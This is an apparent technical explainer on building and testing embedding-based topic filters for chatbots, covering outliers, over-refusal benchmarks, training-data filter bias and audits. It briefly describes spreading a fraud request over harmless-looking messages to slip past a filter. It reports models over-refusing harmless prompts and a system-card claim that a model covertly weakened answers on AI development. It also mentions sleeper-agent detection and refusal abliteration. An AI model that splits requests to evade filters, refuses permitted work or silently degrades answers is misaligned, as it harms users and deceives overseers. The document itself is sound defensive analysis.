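If a filter only blocks or allows text, missing a second violation does no harm when the first triggers a block. But a violation can get through when a permitted subject outweighs the forbidden one, as in the message about cleaning a rifle.

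Dong and colleagues also found that the average cosine similarity between the centroids of their violation categories was 0.09 for texts with a single violation and 0.13 for texts with several. Some of the difference arises because a text with two labels counts towards both centroids. Still, when two centroids are closer, a smaller change can move a text from one category to the other.

### Long texts and conversations

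One threat in a ten-page complaint to a landlord will barely change the embedding, and it will have no effect if it comes after the encoder's length limit. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 uses only the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). An operator should compare the length of real messages with the encoder's limit before fitting the model.

Splitting long texts and screening each part gets round both problems, but every part is another chance for a false alarm. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of permitted passages, and the errors are independent, it will block 18% of permitted documents with 20 passages:

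1 - 0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.18

To keep the false-positive rate for whole documents at 1%, the operator would have to lower the rate for passages to about 0.05%, which means a stricter threshold and lower recall. In practice, passages from one document resemble each other, so their errors would overlap and the increase in the document rate would be smaller.

Conversations cause a similar difficulty. Chehbouni and colleagues quote one from the Anthropic dataset in which a user asks how to pay somebody off the books, then explains that the worker is an illegal immigrant. The chatbot offers to help, and the user replies, "yes, please do". That reply doesn't mention the subject, so a filter that checks only the latest message, as Kong's does by default, has nothing to match.

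A user can also spread a request over several messages that are each acceptable. They might ask how banks usually word their letters, then ask for a polite notice about a suspended account, and finally ask where a link would look natural. These messages suggest fraud only when read together. Screening the last few messages together would give the filter a better chance of catching this, but a long, harmless opening can outweigh the rest, as in any long text.

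### What to do with outliers

Whether to block outliers is a policy decision that depends on the service. A homework helper for children might reasonably refuse anything unfamiliar, but the same policy would annoy many users of a general-purpose assistant, particularly those who have unusual interests or write in a language or dialect that was rare in the corpus.

The outlier group in the example contains about 41 permitted prompts for every violation, so blocking the whole group is a poor option, but checking it more closely is quite a good one. Suppose the operator sends all 5,000 outliers to a slower check that catches 80% of the violations and wrongly blocks 2% of the permitted prompts. Combined with blocking the three clusters, this would give a recall of 81% and a false-positive rate of 10.4%. Blocking every outlier instead would give 85% and 35%. However, a quarter of all traffic would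 have to go through the slower check.

The policy works only if the filter identifies outliers. A model that assigns each message to its nearest centroid rarely does, so its operator should add a test that treats a message as unfamiliar if its highest similarity to any centroid, blocked or permitted, is below a second threshold.

Chehbouni and colleagues raise a related concern that BERTopic tends to force documents into clusters they don't fit, so they fitted separate models to the helpful and harmless halves of their dataset. They mention this only briefly to explain their method, and they didn't measure the effect. Their concern also seems hard to reconcile with the red-team study, in which BERTopic left many records unassigned. It applies more to k-means and the nearest-centroid rule than to BERTopic's default clustering.

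Xie and colleagues forced each of their 21 leftover rules into the closest topic, which made sense because they wanted to compare every rule with some others. But a filter that does the same blocks or allows a message based on a cluster it barely resembles.

### Flagging whatever is unusual

The opposite strategy is to model acceptable text and flag anything that looks different. In principle, this could catch new kinds of violation without any harmful examples. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes one such detector, T3, built using about 40,000 harmless prompts.

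T3 embeds each text with three encoders. A harmless prompt's neighbourhood is the smallest ball around it that contains its nearest few neighbours. T3 counts how many of these neighbourhoods, if any, contain a new text. It also draws a neighbourhood around the new text and counts the harmless prompts inside. A statistical model then flags texts whose measurements would be unusual for a harmless prompt.

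The researchers measured how many safe texts T3 flags when its threshold is loose enough to catch 95% of the harmful ones. The table gives the results for both versions, and its last two columns apply the lower rate to the example with 19,400 permitted prompts and 600 violations.

| Benchmark | False-positive rate at 95% recall | Permitted prompts blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 2.0–2.5% | 400 | 59% |
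| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 15.8–17.3% | 3,100 | 16% |
| OR-Bench (tests refusal of safe prompts that look risky) | 22.2–25.2% | 4,300 | 12% |
| JailbreakBench (varied harmful requests) | 45.4–53.6% | 8,800 | 6% |
| BeaverTails (many kinds of harm) | 78.5–87.6% | 15,200 | 4% |

T3 would be an excellent filter for offensive tweets but unusable on BeaverTails. However, 95% recall is a demanding target, and the alternatives struggled with it too. On JailbreakBench, every other method in the comparison flagged at least two-thirds of the safe texts. On OR-Bench, one version of Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text, did better than T3, flagging 14.8% of the safe texts.

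The 2.0% on OffensEval is roughly a 26-fold improvement on the best alternative in Ganguly and colleagues' results, Google's Perspective API at 51.7%. That is a very large difference, but smaller than the 37-fold improvement they describe, which treats an alternative at 75.2% as the best.

A more serious concern is that the safe and harmful texts came from different sources. According to the paper, the harmful texts came from each benchmark, but the safe ones were held back from the prompt collections used to train T3. On OffensEval, T3 therefore had to tell offensive tweets from harmless instructions to a chatbot, and it could do well partly by recognising tweets. A test with inoffensive tweets as the safe texts would be much more convincing.

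The same doubt applies to T3's strong results in more than a dozen languages. T3 learned only from English text, and a detector that flagged everything in Japanese would also have scored well. The doubt also applies to a test in which attackers rewrote harmful requests as innocent-looking study questions. T3 caught 95% of these while flagging only 4.4% of safe texts, but a school would need to know how often it flags questions from real students.

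T3 defines a new text's neighbourhood using the other texts in the test, so in live traffic the same message may get different scores depending on which messages arrive with it.

The strategy looks most promising for services with a narrow task. When the acceptable texts were maths problems and the others were about philosophy, literature or cooking, nearly all the methods separated them almost perfectly. It also needs relatively few examples, since T3 performed well on most benchmarks with only 500 safe prompts.

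Modelling acceptable text fails when the acceptable examples contain the same kind of material as the harmful ones. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on the Anthropic dataset, treating the replies that annotators had preferred as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. T3 and every other method did about as well as guessing. The researchers blame the "safe" examples, which contain a lot of toxic text. An audit by Chehbouni and colleagues supports this explanation. They labelled 4,200 of the conversations that annotators had chosen as more harmless, and judged 43.7% harmful and only 11.8% acceptable. The remaining 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to give a useful answer. An operator who wants to learn what is normal from stored traffic should therefore remove the violations first.

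## Permitted and forbidden texts on the same subject

Blocking a cluster also blocks every permitted text in it. In the example with 20,000 prompts, adding the medicines cluster to the blocklist raises the overall false-positive rate by about 6 percentage points, but the rate for permitted questions in that cluster is 100%.

A stricter threshold or a smaller cluster would help if the violations lay in one part of the cluster and the permitted texts in another. There is little reason to expect this with general-purpose embeddings, because they mostly encode subject matter. *HarmProfile* (2026) maps the embeddings of harmful texts written by several language models. Most of its harm categories form coherent clusters. Hate, privacy and sexual content are tight and well separated, while fraud and illicit activity spread out and partly overlap with other categories. This shows that embeddings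 are good at sorting harmful texts by subject, but because the map covers only harmful texts, it can't show where a permitted text such as a leaflet on fraud prevention would fall.

### Three matched pairs

Each row below pairs a permitted request with a forbidden one on the same subject.

| Subject | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | A trainer asks how staff can spot a fake message from the IT department | Somebody asks for a fake message from the IT department that staff won't spot |
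| Tracking | Somebody asks how to find a tracker that an ex-partner may have hidden in their car | Somebody asks how to hide a tracker in an ex-partner's car |
| Disease | A student asks why some flu strains spread more easily than others | Somebody asks how to make a flu strain spread more easily |

The nouns in each pair are nearly the same, so BERTopic would probably put both requests in one cluster whose keywords fit both. The instructions to give and to withhold a study drug, which scored 0.96, had the same problem.

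An operator can test the filter by writing pairs of permitted and forbidden texts for every blocked subject. One example to follow is *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026), a study of removing refusals from language models, which sorts 481 harmful prompts into nine categories and matches each category with handwritten harmless prompts on the same subject. The harmless prompts for hacking cover defensive security, network administration and ethical penetration testing. Those for sexual content cover consensual romantic fiction, relationship advice and reproductive health.

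### Scoring responses by similarity to safe ones

*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) measures how much information about safety embeddings contain when the subject stays the same. It tests a simple rule that averages the embeddings of known safe chatbot responses and scores a new response by its cosine similarity to that average. The rule is attractive because it needs no unsafe examples. A recent detector for sleeper agents (models that misbehave when given a hidden trigger) already uses it with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, BERTopic's default encoder. But that detector's triggered responses were about different topics from its safe ones, which made them much easier to detect.

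Kadadekar used three datasets. From BeaverTails, the study kept only prompts with both safe and unsafe responses. From PKU-SafeRLHF, it kept pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. People had labelled both datasets. Kadadekar treats the third, Aegis 2.0, as supporting evidence because a jury of language models had labelled it and its prompts were not matched. The four encoders were BERTopic's default, the larger all-mpnet-base-v2, and two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. For the Qwen2.5 models, the study averaged the internal representations into one embedding per response.

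The results are AUROC scores (areas under the ROC curve). Here the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen safe response scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | Similarity to safe average | Safe average minus unsafe average | Response length alone | Trained linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.509–0.545 | 0.588–0.622 | 0.529 | 0.632–0.695 |
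| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.457–0.501 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.595 | 0.733–0.843 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.358–0.405 | 0.754–0.793 | 0.554 | 0.818–0.857 |

On the human-labelled data, similarity to the safe average was close to useless for telling safe responses from unsafe ones, with an AUROC of 0.457 to 0.545. It was significantly better than chance in one of the eight combinations of dataset and encoder, and significantly worse in two. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the length of the response was a better guide than the embeddings. On Aegis, the unsafe response was usually more similar to the safe average than the safe response was.

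The second rule subtracts the unsafe average from the safe average and measures how far a response lies in the resulting direction. With the same embeddings, its AUROC on the human-labelled data was 0.588 to 0.738. A linear classifier trained on individual labelled responses did better. Embeddings therefore hold some information about safety even when the subject is fixed, but measuring similarity to one average doesn't extract it.

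Kadadekar also scored the prompts without the responses. On the full datasets, before matching, the AUROC was 0.679 to 0.731 for BeaverTails and 0.741 to 0.831 for PKU-SafeRLHF. On the matched sets, it fell to between 0.522 and 0.548 for BeaverTails and to exactly 0.5 for PKU-SafeRLHF, where both responses in a pair share a prompt.

These figures help explain why a topic filter can perform well in a test but poorly in use. Violations are far more common in some subjects than in others, so knowing a text's subject is useful when the test mixes attacks with unrelated harmless text. But knowing the subject doesn't help distinguish permitted from forbidden texts on the same subject.

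### Why safe examples can't fix the direction

A short proof explains why the safe average can fail so badly. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, the average of the safe ones has some length *a* and direction *e*. A response's score is how far its embedding extends along *e*. Safe responses score *a* on average, and unsafe responses average *b*. The rule works on average only if the gap, *a* - *b*, is positive.

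Safe examples determine *a* but say nothing about *b*. Kadadekar shows this by constructing two imaginary sets of unsafe responses that are both compatible with the same safe ones. Suppose *a* is 0.7:

- In the first set, 75% of the unsafe responses point exactly along *e* and 25% point exactly the opposite way. Then *b* = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5, and safe responses score higher by 0.2.
- In the second set, the shares are 95% and 5%. Then *b* = 0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9, and unsafe responses score higher by 0.2.

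The safe examples are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them can never reveal which case applies.

The imaginary sets are extreme, but the real data followed a similar pattern. The safe and unsafe averages pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.825 and 0.999. The unsafe average was often longer, which happens when the texts in a group are more alike.

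Subtracting one average from the other solves the problem of direction. If *μ*<sub>*s*</sub> and *μ*<sub>*u*</sub> are the safe and unsafe averages, the average gap in score becomes:

(*μ*<sub>*s*</sub> - *μ*<sub>*u*</sub>) · (*μ*<sub>*s*</sub> - *μ*<sub>*u*</sub>) = |*μ*<sub>*s*</sub> - *μ*<sub>*u*</sub>|²

A square can't be negative, so safe responses never score lower on average, although the gap may be too small to be useful.

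This method needs unsafe examples, and unlabelled traffic is a poor substitute when it contains few violations. If a share *π* of the traffic is unsafe, subtracting the traffic average from the safe average gives *π*(*μ*<sub>*s*</sub> - *μ*<sub>*u*</sub>), which in theory has the same direction as the difference between the safe and unsafe averages. But at 5% unsafe, the signal is only a twentieth as strong, and other differences between the two samples outweigh it. The AUROC was between 0.460 and 0.563 with such traffic, compared with 0.571 to 0.791 with 80 to 634 labelled unsafe responses taken from other prompts. An operator whose traffic contains few violations should find and label some of them.

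### From safe averages to blocked clusters

Kadadekar didn't test BERTopic or any other filter that blocks clusters. The study scored chatbot responses, while most topic filters screen users' messages. Its averages cover whole datasets instead of single clusters.

The proof still works with the labels swapped, so a centroid built only from known violations shows where violations lie but not whether permitted texts on the same subject are nearer to it or further away. With BERTopic's default encoder, the average embeddings of safe and unsafe responses had a cosine similarity of 0.947 on BeaverTails and 0.967 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Such high similarity doesn't necessarily mean poor separation. The Qwen encoders had even higher similarities, at least 0.997, yet they separated safe from unsafe responses better on both datasets.

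The rest is inference. A BERTopic centroid is the average of everything in the cluster, permitted or not, so the larger group has more influence on it. Take the earlier hacking cluster, in which 15% of prompts are violations. Suppose the average similarity is 0.5 between two prompts of the same kind and 0.475 between a violation and a permitted prompt. The average similarity to the centroid is then about 0.71 for permitted prompts and 0.68 for violations. A stricter threshold would release a slightly larger share of the violations than of the permitted prompts, the reverse of what the operator wants. In general, if both kinds are equally tightly packed, violations are closer to the centroid on average only when they make up more than half of the cluster.

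This arithmetic doesn't apply to HDBSCAN's own assignment rule, which doesn't use centroids. But HDBSCAN needs a sparser region between two groups of texts to separate them, and there is unlikely to be one between permitted and forbidden texts that share a subject and most of their words.

### The cost in permitted text

Kadadekar also set thresholds intended to let through only 5% of unsafe responses, a recall of about 95%. The table shows the share of safe responses that each rule would block at those thresholds with BERTopic's default encoder.

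| Dataset | Similarity to safe average | Safe average minus unsafe average |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 91.8% | 91.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.9% | 83.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 98.1% | 75.5% |

When 5% of unsafe responses were let through, even the best combination of rule, encoder and dataset blocked 71% of safe responses. Letting 10% through helps only a little. With the default encoder, the better rule would still block 75% of the safe responses in PKU-SafeRLHF. Kadadekar concludes that these scores are useful for diagnosis but not as filters.

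The rates would be much lower on ordinary traffic, because most permitted messages have nothing to do with any forbidden subject. These figures are closer to what a nurse might see with a filter for drug misuse, or a security engineer with a filter for hacking.

### Over-refusal in language models

Language models can also refuse a permitted request because of its subject, even though they process the whole request. Researchers call this over-refusal and measure it with harmless prompts that look risky.

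*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that 21 models wrongly refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless prompts in one such test, OR-Bench. Many of these prompts were about persuasion, political disagreement or socially sensitive topics. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused to create a website because its content would be "debatable".

The audit also found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones (*r* = -0.032), so a model that refuses a lot isn't necessarily safer. The models varied far more in their refusal of harmless requests than in their compliance with harmful ones. Because the correlation compares different models, which may not be equally good at telling requests apart, it doesn't show that an operator can loosen a filter without letting through more forbidden text. In a topic filter with a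 fixed encoder, lowering the threshold can only block more of both permitted and forbidden text.

Models that take speech as input also over-refuse. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests them with harmless audio queries that seem harmful. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80% of these queries and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.40%. The average rate fell for every model when the researchers added a written description of the background. A language model can use such context to interpret a request. Added context also changes a text's embedding, but a topic filter uses the embedding only to assign the text to a subject.

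### Claude Fable 5 and biology

The best-known recent case of blocking by subject is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Its safeguards are classifiers (smaller AI models trained on examples based on written rules) rather than topic models, but at launch the biology classifier worked much like a topic filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. When the classifier flagged a query, a less capable Claude model answered instead.

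Users triggered these fallbacks with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that such interventions were a major complaint among developers. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that they were one reason his company's users wanted to rely less on Claude.

AI researchers objected to a different restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Fable 5's 319-page system card, the model would weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling users. By contrast, users were told when the biology and cybersecurity safeguards applied. Secrecy matters for any filter because people can't report a wrongful block they don't know about.

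In August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. In September, Axios reported the same figure for medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users.

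The 85% gives a rough idea of how broad the old classifier was. If the new one still catches everything harmful that the old one caught, at least 85% of the old fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now allows, so the old classifier's precision was at most 15% by the current rules. Anthropic gives no recall for either version and says only that the new one still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. Dual-use requests, which could serve good or bad purposes, remain blocked. They include virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

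A BERTopic filter has no written rules, so the operator can't improve it by adding an exception to them. The operator can instead split the biology cluster, unblock it or add another check.

### The case for broad blocking

Anthropic defends the launch settings, though it knew they would frustrate legitimate users. It argues that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere, and that a single misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

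The text of a request may also reveal too little to distinguish legitimate work from dangerous work. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. This is the best argument for blocking by subject, because anyone can claim to be working on a vaccine, but it is harder to get detailed help with a virus without revealing that the subject is virology. The violations outside blocked clusters show that it is still possible.

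Under the cost rule from the earlier section, if one biology request in 10,000 is dangerous, blocking all biology requests makes sense only if a missed violation is at least 9,999 times as bad as a wrongly blocked request. That is plausible when the violation is help with a biological weapon, but absurd when it is a discussion of cryptocurrency that a bank would rather not have.

If a weaker model gives blocked users 90% of what they wanted, each wrongful block does only a tenth as much harm as a flat refusal. For blocking to be worthwhile, a missed violation then has to be only about 1,000 times as bad as a flat refusal.

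Special access for approved users also helps. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers, and offers selected institutions a less restricted service after checking their governance and safety. Anthropic has a verification programme for life science professionals. Such schemes assess the person or institution, which is the only way to distinguish between two people who send the same request for different reasons. They do little for a student, a patient or a small laboratory that doesn't qualify.

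Broad blocking is easiest to justify when it prevents very little legitimate use. A bank's chatbot could refuse every question about explosives and almost no customer would notice. Biology is a much harder case because Anthropic considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good. The defence of broad blocking there therefore depends on how well the alternatives serve the people it blocks.

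### What training-data filters remove

Fable 5's users could complain, and Anthropic changed the classifier within two months. But when a filter removes text from training data, the people who wrote the text or appear in it are unlikely to find out. Two studies have measured who is disadvantaged by such filtering, though neither tested a topic filter.

In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues ran ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page. The filters select for quality or for English, not for safety. Several of the quality filters are classifiers trained to favor text that resembles a reference collection, such as Wikipedia. Lucy and colleagues found that some of these classifiers act like topic filters.

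In one test, a filter similar to the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 was set to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. It removed 33% of the pages from home inspectors' sites and 24% of those from realtors' sites. When set to keep only the top 10%, it kept 38% of the pages from news correspondents' sites. A filter that ignored occupation would have removed or kept about 10% of each group. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations also tended to score lower, though this effect was small.

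The same thing could happen to an operator who admits only messages similar to a stored collection of acceptable ones. If office workers wrote most of the collection, the filter may reject ordinary questions from plumbers.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) studied filters meant to remove harmful text. They identified the people named in samples of a large web archive and counted how many mentions of them each filter removed. They grouped the people by gender and as "Western" or "post-colonial", and the post-colonial group included some ethnic minorities in Western countries.

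| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for the C4 training corpus | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate speech word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| FastText hate speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |

In every row, a group of women lost the largest share. A fifth filter, Google's Perspective API, removed about 0.1% of mentions in each group.

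Much of the difference seems to come from subject matter. "Sex" and "porn" were among the five most frequent matches for the C4 word list, and pornographic actor was the occupation the harm filters removed most often among Western women. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such material isn't necessarily bad. The hate speech list is harder to defend because its most frequent matches included "married to", so it would remove a sentence that states who someone's husband is.

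Removing more text did not reliably remove more harmful text. A quality filter trained on Wikipedia discarded 15% of the sentences but kept at least 90% of those the harm filters had flagged. One trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to discarded 45% and kept 69% of the flagged sentences. Both quality filters kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than sentences overall.

An operator can run a similar check on a topic filter by comparing removal rates across languages, regions, sources or the groups of people mentioned. Comparing clusters doesn't help, because the filter removes every text in a blocked cluster. If a filter for sexual content removes 2% of all documents but 30% of those about breast cancer, the operator should find out which blocked cluster they were in.

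### Describing what the user wants

Some wrongful blocks come from how the operator words a rule. Cloudflare, whose custom topics use a zero-shot classifier, recommends a short verb phrase of three to six words that states what the user is trying to do. Its documentation compares two descriptions on two prompts:

| Topic description | "Should I invest my savings in index funds?" | "Our finance team just finished the Q3 report." |
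|---|---|---|
| financial advice | Match | Match |
| seeking financial advice | Match | No match |

Adding one word to a topic description avoids a false alarm on a message that mentions finance but doesn't ask for advice. Cloudflare recommends against using "finance" alone because it would match anything from expense reports to questions about prices. It rates "securities and investments" as acceptable, but warns that this phrase also matches news articles.

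The advice is sensible, but Cloudflare gives no error rates, and two example prompts don't show how well it works on real traffic. The examples also contrast mentioning a subject with asking for help with it, which is an easier distinction than one between two requests for help. Even so, a phrase such as "asking how to hide a tracker" might separate the pair about ex-partners.

Changing a topic's name has no effect on how ordinary BERTopic clusters are assigned, because BERTopic doesn't use the names to assign texts. It can affect zero-shot topics, because BERTopic compares each text's embedding with the embedding of the name the operator wrote. But "financial advice" and "seeking financial advice" may have almost the same embedding. The operator can check this before choosing a name by scoring both phrases against a few dozen matched pairs of permitted and forbidden texts.

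## Testing the filter and keeping it current

A BERTopic filter needs a test before launch and regular checks afterwards. Both depend on texts that people have labelled against the written policy.

### Labelling by policy

Labellers should not see a text's cluster, as when estimating violation rates, or the filter's decision. If they label by topic instead of policy, and mark every message about guns as a violation, the test measures only whether BERTopic finds messages about guns. The filter will then score well even if it blocks many messages from hunters that the policy allows.

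The labels in a public test set often follow a different policy from the operator's. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a safety classifier for 14 kinds of harm, whose developers filtered ten public benchmarks for agreement with their own policy before using them. Operators who use a public test set should at least relabel a sample of it under their own policy.

Old moderation decisions are free, but they can be poor labels. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 Reddit communities and report that moderators disputed one case in seven. That figure counts actions, and each disputed comment involves at least two, so the paper's totals imply that moderators disputed at most about 8% of the comments. The true level of disagreement could be higher, because most comments received only one decision and a second moderator might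 have disagreed.

Many disputes began with a bot. In 93% of the cases where a bot acted first and a human last, the human approved the comment straight after the bot removed it. One bot used keywords to enforce a ban on transgender topics, and removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched "tren". An operator who used the bot's log as a test set would count that removal as a correct block. Almost 40% of the comments were in the logs only because moderators had put the whole thread under review, so the decisions on them may have had nothing to do with their text.

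It is unclear how large a part bots play overall. Alipour and colleagues report that 54% of disputed cases involved only humans, but that 87% of disputes started with a bot and ended with a human. These can't both be true of the same set of cases. The communities they studied had volunteered to publish their logs and were mostly political, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

Discarding every text that labellers disagree on would make the test too easy. Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases but only 5% of the undisputed ones, while formatting violations were mostly undisputed. Trolling can occur in texts on any subject, so a topic filter is particularly likely to miss it. It is better to keep the disputed texts and report the filter's errors on them separately.

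A language model can label the clear cases more cheaply than people can, but it may not help with the disputed ones. The best of the six models Alipour and colleagues tested had a macro F1 of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and about 0.51 where human moderators had disagreed, which is barely better than guessing on a balanced set. Newer models may do better.

Even a few labelling errors can distort the results when violations are rare. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 texts in a test set are violations, and a single labeller misses 10% of them and wrongly marks 2% of the permitted texts as violations. The labeller would then mark 64 texts as violations, of which 45 are real. Measured against these labels, a perfect filter would have a recall of 45 in 64, or about 70%.

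### Splitting the texts

The operator needs three separate sets of texts: one to fit the model, one to choose thresholds (the validation set) and one for the final test. Ideally the test texts are the most recent, because the filter will screen future traffic.

Near-duplicates should all go in either the fitting corpus or the test set. A collection of 1,000 jailbreak prompts may consist of 40 templates with different requests pasted in. If copies of one template are in both sets, the filter is tested on text nearly identical to what it was fitted on, and its recall will look too high. Different answers to one prompt should also stay in the same set, because the prompt's subject alone can reveal the label, as happened in the study of safe averages before its prompts were matched.

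Comparing embeddings quickly finds near-duplicates, but the operator shouldn't delete them automatically. An instruction to give a study drug and one to withhold it had a similarity score of 0.96, so automatic deletion could remove the matched pairs that the test needs.

To estimate how the filter will handle new kinds of harm, the operator can remove every request of one harmful type, such as requests for forged documents, from the fitting corpus and the validation set, refit the model, and test it on the removed requests. Repeating this for each type gives a fairer picture than a single trial. If recall is 80% on familiar types and 15% on held-out ones, 15% is the better guess for new types.

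The test set also needs permitted texts on every blocked subject. Without them, a topic filter can look perfect if the violations in the test come from a few distinctive subjects. The table shows the same filter's results on three test sets drawn mostly from the earlier example with 20,000 prompts. The filter blocks only cluster A, which is about weapon building, and assigns every prompt to the right cluster.

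| Test set | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 210 violations and 1,000 questions about recipes and homework | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| A's 210 violations and its 90 permitted prompts | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| All 20,000 prompts | 35% | 70% | 0.5% |

The first test measures only whether the filter can distinguish weapons from recipes. An operator needs both the second test, which shows that the filter can't distinguish permitted questions about weapons from forbidden ones, and the third, which shows that most violations have nothing to do with weapons.

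### Setting thresholds and reporting errors

The operator should choose every threshold and every cluster to block before looking at the test results. If the operator tries ten thresholds on the test set and reports the best result, that result will partly reflect luck.

A threshold that looks right on a small validation set can also be quite wrong in use. If it blocks 10 of 1,000 permitted texts, the measured false-positive rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

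To compare two filters fairly, the operator can measure their recall at the same false-positive rate. *Iris Content Guard* does this on its developers' own benchmark, with false positives limited to 5%. The classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests, against 66.1% for the next best model. Language models that reason from a prompt did much worse under this limit than without it, because their scores cluster near 0 or 1 and leave few useful thresholds. A false-positive rate of 5% is still rather high. In the example with 20,000 prompts, a filter with that rate and a recall of 78.6% would block about 470 violations and 970 permitted prompts, for a precision of 33%.

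The final report should give errors for each blocked cluster, for the permitted clusters combined and for the outlier group. For clusters with few test texts, it should give counts as well as percentages, since "50% precision" could mean one correct block out of two.

### What an empty sample proves

Suppose the operator labels 300 random texts from the outlier group and finds no violations. If a share *p* of the group were violations, the chance of finding none in *n* texts would be (1 - *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with an empty sample:

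*p* = 1 - 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

If a sample of 300 texts contains no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%, or about 50 violations in a group of 5,000. Lowering the bound to 10 violations would take a sample of roughly 1,500 texts with no violations. If the sample of 300 contains one violation, the bound rises to about 1.6%, or nearly 80 texts in the group.

The approximation 3/*n* is known as the rule of three. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Beyond Simulations* to Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Clinicians read 600 random conversations and found six that involved suicide or self-harm. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600 conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate was 0.50%.

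This bound covers all conversations, but only 1% of the sample involved suicide or self-harm, so a failure rate of 0.50% would mean that about half of those conversations went wrong. For the six relevant conversations alone, the same formula gives an upper bound of 39%. An operator who wants to measure a filter's recall likewise needs a large sample of violations, because harmless messages don't affect recall.

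Random sampling also finds few of the rare misses. In a larger audit, Stamatis and colleagues had a language model judge 20,000 conversations, and clinicians reviewed those that the model flagged but Ash's separate safety classifier did not. The clinicians confirmed that the classifier had missed 80 conversations, although the chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. A random sample of 600 would have contained only two or three of the 80.

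The classifier first uses embeddings to pick out potentially relevant messages, which a language model then verifies. It caught 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged. Even if all 456 were correct, its recall among the flagged conversations was at most 85%, though either stage could have caused a miss.

### Using clusters to audit a filter

Clusters can help an operator check a filter without deciding what it blocks. This kind of audit goes back to Clio, an Anthropic system for studying how people use its chatbot, Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it groups conversations:

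1. A Claude model summarises each conversation by answering a question, such as what task the user wants done.
2. The system embeds the summaries and uses k-means to sort them into clusters, often thousands of them.
3. Another Claude model names each cluster from a sample of its summaries and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy.

Clustering summaries instead of raw text gives the analyst some control over what counts as similar. If each summary answers a question about the user's task, translation requests may be grouped together whatever they are about, while BERTopic would probably spread the original messages across many subjects.

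For the audit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5. Tamkin and colleagues then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, and the clusters of interest were those where the two measures diverged.

Many flags on conversations of low concern suggested false alarms. The classifiers flagged requests for CV advice, probably because CVs contain so much personal information. They also flagged security-related programming questions and conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

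Clusters that were rated highly concerning but had few flagged conversations suggested that the classifiers were missing harmful content. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for uncensored novels with extreme sex and violence, and only 31% in a cluster of unrestricted roleplay on sensitive themes.

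The audit assumes the concern scores are correct. On 200 conversations, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, which is good but leaves room for mistakes. The audit also can't find a problem that both Claude and the classifiers overlook. Averages can hide scattered misses. If a cluster of 1,000 conversations contains 10 serious violations and the classifiers miss them all, those 10 raise the average concern score by at most 0.04. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

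They also had authorised staff review suspicious clusters and the accounts behind them before taking action, partly because automatic action on a cluster could punish innocent users.

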